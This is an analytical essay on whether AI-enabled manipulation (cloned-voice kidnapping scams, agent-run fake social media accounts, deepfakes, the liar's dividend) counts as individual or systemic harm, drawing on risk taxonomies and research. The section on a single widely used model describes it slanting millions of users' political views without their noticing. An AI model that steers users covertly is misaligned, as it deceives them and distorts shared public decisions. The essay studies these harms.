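# Whether information manipulation by AI counts as a systemic rather than individual harm

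## Individual harm, systemic risk and what AI manipulation covers

General-purpose AI means a model, or a system built on one, that can do many different tasks. Large language models, which answer questions and write text on request, are the best-known kind; others produce speech, images or video. People use these systems to deceive, impersonate and persuade others, and the systems sometimes mislead their users without anyone intending it. Few people doubt that this can harm the person on the receiving end. Legislators, AI developers and the compilers of risk taxonomies (published lists that sort the ways AI can do harm) disagree about whether it also damages something larger, such as an election or the public's supply of reliable information.

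Two cases that newspapers reported in 2026 show the range of harms from AI manipulation. In the first, a stranger called Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, one morning in May and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work the whole time (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*).

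Unlike the Del Mastro case, the other case does not centre on one person. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, summarised a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without a person prompting each step) to run thousands of fake social media accounts. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, operated about 1,000 of these accounts ahead of the Israeli elections, and they posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research. Its co-founder said the agents, which left comments to boost engagement, were not very successful.

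Del Mastro can state exactly how much money she lost, but it is much harder to name a victim of the IntelEye accounts. Any harm they did was to a debate that all Israeli voters share. They may have done none if hardly anyone noticed them, though a reasonable person could still worry about many more accounts like them.

### The basic terms

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. The word implies intent when applied to a human speaker, but a model's intent is hard to establish, so it is usually more practical to ask whether the output misled someone and whether a person set the system up to do so.

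Impersonation is deception about who is speaking. The daughter's cloned voice is a plain case because it copies a real person. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes a looser case, in which a Russian and an Iranian operation spread their messages through false-front journalists and a think tank. An invented journalist doesn't copy a real person, but still misleads readers about where the message comes from.

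Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. It is not wrong in itself, and a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking is persuading. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by hiding the speaker's purpose or by exploiting fear and haste. The caller who barked at Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house at once was manipulating her as well as deceiving her. Manipulation does not require a false statement. If a thousand fake accounts post the same accurate argument about taxes, readers are still misled about how many people hold that view.

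Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person or system passing it on. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. A campaign that posts a false claim to deceive voters is spreading disinformation, and a reader who believes the same claim and forwards it is spreading misinformation. A chatbot that gives a voter last year's polling date also produces misinformation, even though no one intended to deceive the voter.

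Most of this is called *information manipulation*, which covers deception, impersonation, and covert or misleading influence on what people believe or do. It excludes open and honest persuasion. It also differs from *misuse*, which is harm that someone deliberately uses AI to cause. The kidnapping call was an example of misuse, but the wrong polling date was not.

### Harm, risk and who bears them

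Harm is a setback that has happened, while risk concerns setbacks that may happen. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and counts the breach of a right as such a setback. A candidate who loses because a rival argued better has suffered a setback but no harm in this sense, because the setback was not wrongful.

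Risk, on the other hand, combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines it this way. A grave risk can therefore exist where no harm has yet occurred. Del Mastro's loss is certain but small by the standards of a whole country. A campaign of fake accounts may fail completely and still have carried a serious risk, if it had even a modest chance of spoiling an election. The distinction matters because the evidence of harm is unsettled. According to DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns move public opinion remains an open question. A count of fake accounts is therefore not a measure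 of harm.

Smuha sorts harms by whose interest suffers. *Individual harm* falls on an identifiable person, as in the call to Del Mastro. *Collective harm* is the sum of the harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another, and includes nothing beyond those individual harms. The victims of AI-assisted scams form such a group. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance which estimated that scams took roughly $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025. In the survey, 12 percent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake (synthetic audio or video of a person), and the true share may be higher because victims do not always realise that AI was used.

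*Societal harm* is a setback to an interest that society holds in common, over and above the sum of its members' individual interests. Smuha gives the example of a campaign that profiles people from their personal data and targets each of them with messages designed to sway their vote, as in the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal. The targeted voters are harmed individually, but people who never received a message also have an interest in an election free of interference. Smuha does not try to show that Cambridge Analytica changed a result, and the distinction between individual and societal harm does not depend on whether it did. The example does rely on the premise that a shared interest can be harmed separately from the people who share it, which is open to dispute.

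A single practice can cause all three kinds of harm at once, but they tend to develop differently. Societal harm often appears late, and it typically comes from a practice being repeated, often by many actors, so that no single one feels responsible. Smuha gives three reasons why the remedies available to individuals also fail to address it. People may not know that anyone manipulated them (the knowledge gap problem). If they do know, their own share of the damage may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem). For example, a voter who scrolled past three fake comments is unlikely to sue, even if thirty thousand others scrolled past them too. People may also have consented to the use of their data in return for some convenience, without regard to what others lose by it (the egocentrism problem).

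### From bank runs to AI

"Societal" describes who bears a harm, while "systemic" describes how things fail and, strictly speaking, applies to risk. Systemic risk, a term from banking, is the risk that a whole system fails or degrades.

The classic case of systemic risk is the bank run. A bank keeps only a small part of its deposits as cash, often less than five percent, so if enough depositors panic and ask for their money on the same day, the bank cannot pay them and fails. Banks also lend to and hold deposits with one another, so one bank's default can leave a second unable to pay its debts, which can then cause a third to default. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) illustrates this process with the Great Depression, when about two thousand American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933.

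One of the most cited definitions of systemic risk comes from *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003), which describes it as the danger that a system breaks down as a whole, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". In such a breakdown, most or all of the parts move together. Kaufman and Scott found three explanations of how this happens. The first is a shock big enough to hit nearly everything at once. The second is a chain reaction in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on Bank C, and the defaults continue until they reach a bank with enough capital to absorb the loss. The third requires no direct link between banks. When one bank fails, depositors wonder which others have made the same bad investments, cannot tell quickly, and withdraw their money from sound and unsound banks alike.

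That last idea is closest to information manipulation. People who cannot tell real recordings from fakes may stop trusting the real ones, much as depositors abandon sound banks. This is only an analogy, and research on banking gives a reason to be cautious about it. Kaufman and Scott looked for contagion in the American record and found very little that had brought down solvent banks. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. Congressional staff calculated that if those banks had lost sixty cents on every dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, only 27 of them would have become insolvent. Schwarcz, however, interprets the Depression as a time when failing banks did drag down many otherwise solvent ones, and Kaufman and Scott were writing before the crisis of 2008. Both sides could still check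 who owed what to whom and how much capital was available to absorb losses.

Schwarcz complained that existing definitions of systemic risk had little in common except a trigger event that sets off a chain of bad economic consequences. Under the working definition in *Systemic Risk*, an economic shock must trigger either the failure of a chain of markets or institutions or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and capital must become more expensive or scarcer as a result. Schwarcz also warned against using "systemic" uncritically, after the event, as a political label for any large failure, a warning that applies well beyond finance.

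European law had addressed systemic risk in payment systems since the 1990s, as Hacker and colleagues note, and it gave the term a larger role after the 2008 financial crisis. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created a board to oversee the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system with the potential for "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Disruption is enough to meet this definition, even if the system doesn't collapse and one failure doesn't set off others. The definition emphasizes the harm that disruption could do outside finance. The European Union later amended it to also name the economy of a single member state.

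The contrast between the whole and its parts carried over to AI. Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and found four features: the harm is large in scale, it can exceed the sum of individual harms, it may be irreversible, and it spreads through connections in ways that are hard to predict. By this standard, a bank customer who loses money to a cloned voice suffers an individual harm, whereas the harm would be systemic if an electorate could no longer find out what its candidates said.

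However, the word "systemic" has less measurement behind it in AI policy than in banking, where people already disagreed about the term. The 2010 regulation defines the financial system as institutions, markets, products and infrastructure, and its supervisors can collect balance sheets. It is far less clear where the system of public information begins and ends, and there is no equivalent of a capital ratio to show how much falsehood it can absorb.

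### What depends on the label

Whether a harm counts as individual or systemic determines who has to act, when, and on what evidence. The law mostly deals with individual harm after it is done. The Martinez police began investigating after the money had gone, with a phone call and a set of wire transfers to go on, and Del Mastro does not expect to get anything back. A finding of systemic risk shifts the duty to companies and requires them to act before any harm occurs. Under the AI Act, as Hacker and colleagues explain, all providers of general-purpose models have some transparency duties, but only those whose models carry systemic risk must meet the substantial duties to manage it. The evidence therefore has to come from model tests and forecasts rather than a victim's losses. Smuha recommends something similar, modelled on environmental law, in which a developer assesses a project's effects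 in advance and no neighbour has to prove an injury first. In finance, public money is also at stake, and Taylor writes in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that a clear definition would set limits on government bailouts. Defining systemic risk too broadly burdens model providers with frauds that banks and police may be better placed to stop, while defining it too narrowly can leave nobody responsible. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that such a gap already exists, because EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm and do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

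### The order of decisions

The technique is a poor guide to whether a harm is individual or systemic, because software that can imitate a daughter can also imitate a candidate. A better starting point is which interest was harmed and whether the harm extends beyond the people deceived. The next step is to find the matching category in the published taxonomies, though a heading such as "fraud" or "disinformation" may already assume a particular kind of victim. The case can then be checked against the legal test, which in the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models, and against the thresholds at which AI developers treat a harm as severe. Showing that a case meets these criteria requires evidence on how far AI shifts beliefs and votes, and on whether elections, trust or public information have in fact suffered. A case like the Martinez call will be ruled out as systemic early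 in this sequence, but the IntelEye accounts have to go through every step.

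## Deciding whether the harm goes beyond the people deceived

If a bank repaid Deborah Del Mastro the money she wired to Mexico and compensated her for the terror, very little harm would remain. The harm from the thousand IntelEye accounts is much harder to imagine repairing. Most Israelis who scrolled past them lost nothing that could be returned, and voters who never saw the accounts had as much at stake in an honest debate as those who saw many of them.

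A first question for any case of information manipulation is whether any harm would remain if every victim got back what they had lost. If no harm would remain, the harm is individual, or collective where there are many victims. If some would remain, the manipulation may also have damaged something people hold in common.

The repayment is imaginary, so it covers even losses that no court could repair. If someone dies from following a chatbot's false medical advice, nobody can undo the death, but the loss is still that person's and their family's. The repayment also has to cover people whom the manipulation hurt without deceiving them. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe deceives the viewers and injures the candidate, who knows it is fake. The damage to the candidate's reputation is a loss to one identifiable person, so it must be repaid too. If the video also swung the election, the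 voters' loss of a fair contest remains after the repayment. That remainder establishes only that the harm is societal. To call the harm systemic, one also has to show that it could make a whole system fail or work worse.

### The four criteria

The four features that Hacker and colleagues found in older definitions of systemic risk can serve as criteria for that further step. The first is scale and scope. The harm must reach large portions of an entire system, so it should be measured as a share of the electorate, for example, rather than as a number of people. The second is whether the harm exceeds the total of the individual harms, which the repayment question is meant to test. (Hacker and colleagues call such a harm "collective", but Smuha uses that word for a mere sum of individual harms and would call this one "societal".) The third is whether the harm may be irreversible. A newspaper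 can correct a false rumour about a candidate the next day, but it is hard to rerun an election that the rumour decided. The fourth is complexity, meaning that the parts of the system connect in ways that let damage spread, so nobody can fully predict where it will end up.

Hacker and colleagues write that the harm "at times" exceeds the total harm to individuals and is "potentially" irreversible, so a case can still count even if someone could undo the damage. The comparison with the individual total still probably deserves the most weight, because a harm can be large, lasting and quick to spread and yet consist entirely of private losses, as when a computer virus wipes the family photographs from millions of laptops.

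The same paper distinguishes four levels at which systemic risk can arise: a single model that many services depend on, several models that fail in the same way, a model inside a large platform, and a model inside an institution such as a police force or a bank. Fake accounts most resemble the platform case, because a recommendation system may spread whatever draws a reaction, including the agents' comments.

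The number of victims is not a substitute for these criteria. The scams in the survey that Arshad cites hit millions of Americans in a single year, yet banks kept clearing payments, and repaying the victims would remove most of the harm. Fraud on this scale could become systemic if people stopped trusting calls from their bank, or bank transfers altogether, but that further effect would need its own evidence.

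By contrast, deceiving one official or raising doubt among a few soldiers can matter more to a state than a false belief among millions of shoppers. If a cloned voice of the interior minister orders an election official to close a city's polling stations at noon, the official loses nothing, but thousands of people cannot vote. Something similar happened in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months when a video of him came out in late 2018. Some opponents said that a machine had generated the video and that Bongo was dead. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed military coup (Rini, 2020, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*).

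### Small acts that add up

Most manipulation has no such dramatic target. It consists of a great many comments, images and chatbot answers, each too slight to matter. The oldest argument for a systemic reading comes from philosophers who worked on pollution. Joel Feinberg defined an accumulative harm as a harm to some person that the actions of many people bring about, when no single person's action is enough to cause it. The usual example, which Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, repeats, is car exhaust: no one car emits enough to hurt anybody, but the fumes of many cars can reach an unhealthy level. Applied to manipulation, the argument runs:

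1. A single fake comment or misleading answer does no noticeable harm.
2. Very large numbers of them can spoil a debate that everyone relies on.
3. A harm can be real even though no single act was sufficient to cause it.
4. So manipulation can do serious harm that nobody will find by examining the messages, or the people who received them, one at a time.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, follows this pattern when it lists "epistemic erosion", the gradual decay of how people form and check knowledge, among accumulative systemic risks. On this account, no single deployment of AI undermines shared knowledge, but the deployments together do.

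A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that the harm is only individual. Smog does its harm to particular people, by damaging their lungs. Likewise, if a spoiled debate is bad, it must be bad for particular people, and the whole harm should be the sum of their losses. Anyone who added a harm to "society" would then be counting the same losses twice or, worse, inventing a victim. Feinberg's own definition supports the sceptic, since it refers to harm to some person. The word "accumulative" describes how a harm comes about and leaves open who suffers it.

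Smuha denies that societal harm reduces to individual or collective harm. That seems right, and it is compatible with the view that all harm is ultimately harm to people. Some losses can't be divided among the people who suffer them. A court could not, for example, value each voter's share of a fair election and give it back. Kernohan reaches a similar conclusion about law, arguing that the leading theories of individual rights cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative. On this view, regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests rather than to enforce their rights.

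The sceptic is right about some cases, because difficulty in proving who was harmed doesn't show that the harm is societal. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) distinguishes AI injuries that statistics can demonstrate only for a group from conduct that may give no individual grounds to sue but does substantial collective harm. Suppose a chatbot's slanted financial advice makes two percent more of its users lose their savings, and nobody can tell which users they are. The harm can be proved only for the group, but the losses are private, and repaying the affected users would remedy all of it.

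If one comment has no effect at all, a million comments should have no effect either. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) describes the gap between a single act that is almost or perhaps entirely harmless and the harm that millions of such acts cause. For fake accounts, the gap is fairly easy to explain. Either each comment slightly shifts the apparent balance of opinion, or there is a point at which readers conclude that "everyone" thinks so, and any comment might be the one that reaches it. Neither possibility proves that a given campaign came close to that point.

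### Knowledge as a shared good

One view is that such a campaign would damage reliable public information, which is a public good. Nobody can be shut out of a public good, such as street lighting, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Rini's argument about deepfakes is the most careful version of this view.

People learn most of what they know about public events from what others tell them, and they can rely on it partly because liars risk exposure. Recordings raise that risk. Sometimes they correct a lie outright, as when a tape from June 1972 showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, they make speakers more honest, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop, and it benefits everyone, including people who never watch the recordings.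 If repeated public disputes over possible fakes taught people that they could reasonably dispute any recording, speakers would have less to fear and everyone would have less reason to trust what strangers report, even if nobody had ever believed a deepfake.

The philosopher Don Fallis raises a similar worry by asking how much viewers can learn from a video. He told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that if fakes are easy to make, a video or photograph would prove no more than a sketch does. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) develops the idea using a theory of how much information a signal carries.

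In a hypothetical case, a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister did, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it surfaces; if not, there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone circulates a fake. After seeing such a video, the viewer should put the probability of the bribe at (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.001), or about 98 percent. If the chance of a fake rises to 10 percent, that probability falls to about 36 percent. The video has lost most of its value as evidence, even though it may be genuine and the viewer may believe nothing false. *Real Fakes*, another philosophical treatment of the subject, argues more generally that fakes can interfere with knowledge even where they leave true beliefs in place.

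Buchheim and Abiri (2022), in *Beyond True and False*, apply the same idea to fake news in general, arguing that it does harm mainly by eroding common standards for what to believe and only secondarily by misleading people. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) examines an economic parallel, a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which a person who works something out also adds a little to what everybody knows. If AI gives people the answer directly, they may stop making the effort, and shared knowledge shrinks even though each person chose sensibly. As partial evidence, the paper cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Neither the model nor the Stack Overflow decline involves deception, so they support only the premise that shared knowledge can decline without an identifiable victim.

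The best objection to calling the harm systemic is that societies have dealt with faked images before. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, points out that photographers were retouching and combining pictures almost from the start. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later Eugène Appert sold staged montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune as real scenes. Newspapers went on altering pictures by hand for decades. The profession eventually changed. By the late 1890s American journalists had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and news photographers later used it to police their own trade.

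Habgood-Coote concludes that people have always relied on a practice with norms, not on the camera alone. Some photographers broke those norms, and deepfakes mean that more people break them. On this view, video becomes less trustworthy, but the change is one of degree rather than kind. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* uses the same reasoning to explain why the collapse that seemed imminent in 2018 did not happen.

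Habgood-Coote also stressed that most deepfakes were clumsy, such as the 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky, and that a good one took a lot of skill and data. This part of the case is now dated, since Del Mastro's caller needed only a convincing cry for help. But the historical argument doesn't rely on the fakes being bad, and Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that believability does not depend simply on technical quality.

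Rini anticipated the comparison with Photoshop and gives several reasons to doubt it. People find moving, talking recordings more gripping than stills. A faker with machine learning can produce a second, matching "recording" overnight when someone challenges the first, and can flood the public with contradictory versions of one event. The most interesting reason is that doubts about photographs did little damage because people could still ask for the video. In late 2019, when a photo seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist went looking for the footage. If people stop trusting video, they have no obvious record to turn to instead. Habgood-Coote offers an alternative in which people check different sources against one another without treating any as the foundation.

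The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Even Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes lower the standing of beliefs based on video. That loss affects every viewer, so the harm extends beyond the people deceived. The history is mainly relevant to whether the loss is irreversible, and it is good evidence that trust can recover. But newspapers took roughly half a century to build the norms that restored trust, long enough for a country to hold a dozen elections. Rini calls this kind of interval a transition cost.

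### The liar's dividend

When the public trusts recordings less, guilty people can benefit. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. They argue that once the public knows recordings can be faked, it has some reason to doubt genuine ones. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, without ever using AI, and keep some of the support they would otherwise have lost. Voters then lose part of their power to hold politicians to account, including those who saw through the lie.

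Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the middle step in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal, in which one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office or running) had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the studies, the politician then either said nothing or called the story false. One version of the denial suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other rallied supporters against the opponents and media supposedly behind the story. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

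Two of the studies, nearly two years apart, used the same design for text and video. The gains in support, compared with saying nothing, were as follows, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary, on which 0.2 counts as a medium effect in this field):

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant |
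| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | not significant | 0.14 |

There is strong evidence that politicians can reduce opposition by calling a text report of a scandal fake. In the 2021 study, about 44 percent of readers opposed the politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent when the politician called the story fake. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. It is less clear whether people believed the denial. Earlier studies found no significant change in belief in the scandal, but the last one, which used a clearer question, found that belief fell from 44 percent to about 36 percent.

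These results only partly fit the argument that deepfakes make recordings easier to deny, because falsely calling a scandal misinformation mostly failed when there was a recording. In a separate study of scandals reported in text, calling the story misinformation won more support than apologising (by 0.10 standard deviations), but its advantage over a simple denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians could lie about scandals long before AI, so the liar's dividend may owe little to it. Schiff and colleagues reply that simple denials might also work better when fakes are common, but their design could not test this.

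The researchers also expected the lies to reduce trust in the media, which would have been the clearest sign of damage beyond the case at hand. The lies had no significant effect on trust compared with silence. However, only 23 to 33 percent of people in the comparison groups trusted the media, which left limited room for a fall, and each participant saw only one or two such denials. The video results also predate the spread of good video generators. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes dropped from 22 to 8 percent between the two video studies, and a denial first worked against video in the later study. So there is good evidence that a politician can escape some of the blame for a written report by lying about it, but so far little evidence that this weakens public information in general.

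### One model, millions of users

The arguments so far involve many separate deceivers, but a single widely used model could cause similar harm without any deceiver. When hundreds of services run on one model, a slant in its output turns up in all of them, which Hacker and colleagues call a monoculture effect. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the worry to knowledge, since AI agents that search and summarise for people could favour certain ways of framing problems and weighing evidence.

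The argument that the harm is systemic needs three premises: very many people consult the same model, the model leans slightly in one direction without their noticing, and public decisions depend on individual errors partly cancelling out, which errors in the same direction cannot do. If ten million voters use a model that moves one in a hundred of them towards the same candidate, that candidate gains 100,000 votes. If the same voters used many models with unrelated leanings, most of the shifts would offset each other. So an influence too weak for any user to complain about could still change a result that applies to everyone.

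One objection to calling the harm systemic is that newspapers and broadcasters have always pushed large audiences one way, and few people would call a popular newspaper a systemic risk. If the model's leaning is open and its claims are true, its influence may not even be manipulation. But a newspaper prints the same page for everyone, so rivals can read and answer it, whereas a chatbot gives each user a private and slightly different reply. Competition between models may not help much if they share training data, since they could then lean the same way. This answer to the objection applies only to influence that is hidden or misleading. The case for systemic harm also depends on the size of the shift, since a lean that moves one voter in a hundred thousand would hardly ever matter.

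### The slow route to catastrophe

The most ambitious argument links manipulation to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in what humanity can achieve. Most writing on existential risk focuses on one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes an accumulative route, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

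The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how interacting parts produce effects that none of them produces alone. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so when AI disturbs one of them, the disturbance can spread to the others and grow. Even a modest disturbance can make a fragile system collapse. Harms that a society could survive one at a time may therefore destroy it together. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world of 2040, where manipulation has polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible, and where each successful deception makes the next one easier. That world also suffers from insecure devices, mass surveillance, rights violations and the loss of nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh assigns no probabilities to this thought experiment and leaves open where the critical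 thresholds lie. Manipulation is one of several causes in the scenario, which is a much weaker claim than saying that manipulation alone could bring down a society.

The word "systemic" is most likely to become too broad here. If adding to a society's fragility is enough, then unemployment and lazy journalism qualify, and so does the kidnapping call, since it no doubt made one family in Martinez a little more suspicious of phone calls. The term would then exclude nothing and be no use for classifying cases. Hacker and colleagues share this worry and complain that people treat systemic risk as something they know when they see it. They also report an argument by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario that different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them.

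They argue that whoever calls a risk systemic should identify the mechanism by which a local failure would spread, and then measure and monitor it. Kasirzadeh's definition of a system helps make this concrete, because it requires parts, dependencies between them and a boundary. For the IntelEye accounts, one could name the Israeli election debate as the system and voters' sense of what other voters think as the thing at risk. Fake comments would affect a platform's ranking, the ranking would mislead voters about what others think, and that mistaken sense would affect their votes. Each step could be shown to be false, which is a strength of this approach. Nobody can trace a similar path from one ransom call to the failure of the telephone network or the banks, so the harm from that call remains individual.

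### Who applies the label, and whom it leaves out

A tighter definition does not settle who gets to apply it, which matters a great deal for political speech. Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*, argues that the term "fake news" has no fixed meaning but always functions to restrict what people may say in ways that serve the powerful. Coady sees the term itself as the threat to democracy. The experiments on the liar's dividend give this argument some support, since they show that politicians can benefit from making that accusation. An official with the power to declare a story a systemic risk would hold a stronger version of the same tool. Hacker and colleagues cite legal scholars who similarly fear that vague rules on systemic risk delegate too much political discretion and invite political pressure.

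*The liberal conception of free speech and its limits* answers that freedom has always had reasonable limits in a liberal society, and that rules against lies and disinformation need not violate free speech. Such rules can therefore be legitimate in principle, but a government might still draw them unfairly three weeks before an election. A more practical safeguard is to judge conduct before content. The IntelEye accounts posted both for and against Netanyahu, and an official could object to a thousand invented citizens without ruling on what they wrote. This safeguard works well for fake identities and hidden sponsors, but much less well when a real person says something misleading under their own name, so Coady's objection still stands in those cases.

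The remaining objection is that calling the harm systemic focuses attention on elections and public knowledge, and may lead us to overlook the people whom AI hurts now. Deeptrace, a security firm, tracked 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, and 96 percent of them were pornography, according to figures that Rini cites. Habgood-Coote notes that New York's *Evening Graphic* was already printing sexualised composite pictures of women in the 1920s, and argues that when people did not follow proper norms for photography, racialised minorities bore most of the harm. Predictions about the end of truth can draw attention and money away from the people already being hurt.

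The danger comes from treating the two labels as mutually exclusive. Hacker and colleagues describe the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as a nearly perfect example of systemic risk. Grok produced intimate images at scale without the consent of the people shown. Each of those people has an individual claim, but compensating them would leave in place the link between model and platform that multiplied the images, which is a separate problem. Shared losses also affect some people more than others. Rini points out that smartphone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a public that disbelieved them, so if video can no longer settle disputes, people whose word is already discounted have the most to lose.

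## Finding the category in published risk taxonomies

Before Taiwan's 2024 election, a deepfake video falsely showed US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing military support for the Democratic Progressive Party. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) gives the video as an example of political disinformation. It could also reasonably go under impersonation, defamation, misuse or damage to democracy, which are all headings in published classifications of AI harm. These headings are compatible because they describe different aspects of the video.

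### Cause, victim, mechanism and scale

Many taxonomies sort risks by cause. The Wittman video would count as misuse, because somebody made it to mislead. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) divides cause into three parts: whether a human or an AI system made the decision that led to the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. If a chatbot had invented the same endorsement when a Taiwanese voter asked about Wittman, the voter would hold the same false belief, but the cause would be an AI system and the harm would be unintentional.

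A taxonomy can also sort by victim. Li and Bickersteth's *Existing Risks of Generative AI* separates the people and organisations that interact with a system, such as its users and developers, from those that do not (other individuals, other organisations, communities and society). One incident can have victims of several kinds. When a Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, the paper counted both the lawyer, who used the chatbot, and the client, who did not, as victims. The Wittman video likewise may have harmed both Wittman and Taiwan's voters.

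Sorting by mechanism means asking how the harm comes about. The Wittman video and the call to Deborah Del Mastro both used impersonation, so they belong together, although the video was aimed at an election and the call at a mother's savings. The last axis, scale, is how many people or how much of a system the harm reaches. If only forty people had watched the Wittman video, its scale would be very small, but it would still count as misuse and as impersonation.

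Most published lists mix these axes. "Malicious use" is a cause and "democracy" is an interest that could suffer, so a deliberate attack on an election fits under either heading in a list that has both. Compilers often have to pick one, and readers may learn very little from that choice about who was hurt.

### Three earlier lists

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the system that failed or the person who abused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the conditions and incentives under which everyone acts. An investigator who treats the Wittman video as misuse will look for its maker, while one who takes the structural perspective will ask why such a video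 had become cheap to produce and slow to disprove. They offered these as perspectives, so more than one can be applied to the same event.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, published in 2021 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, lists 21 risks in six areas, and most later lists build on it. It sorts most manipulation by intent. If a model misleads people without anyone intending it, the harm falls under misinformation harms, which also include growing distrust of shared information. Cheaper disinformation and more targeted fraud fall under malicious uses. A third area, on human-computer interaction, covers chatbots that exploit the trust of users who treat them as human. As Rao and colleagues recount, a 2023 version by Weidinger and others added a separate axis for where harms originate, with layers for a model's capabilities, its interaction with people and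 its systemic impact. An assessor could therefore classify a harm under malicious uses and also look for it at the systemic layer.

The *Generative AI Profile*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, lists twelve risks. "Confabulation" covers false statements that a model presents with confidence. "Information integrity" covers content that blurs fact and fiction, as well as large disinformation campaigns. This second category is defined mostly by what is harmed, and it includes both accidents and misuse. None of the twelve headings names fraud. Phishing appears under information security, where phone scams that use cloned voices fit only loosely. The profile treats scope separately, noting that a risk may arise in one model, in one application or across an ecosystem.

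### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues tried to bring such lists together. Their repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies in its 2025 update. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a later total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The repository extends Weidinger's six areas to seven domains with 24 subdomains. Four subdomains cover most information manipulation. The percentages come from the 2025 update.

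| Subdomain | What belongs there | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI that inadvertently produces or spreads falsehoods | 3% | 37% |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared picture of events | 1% | 16% |
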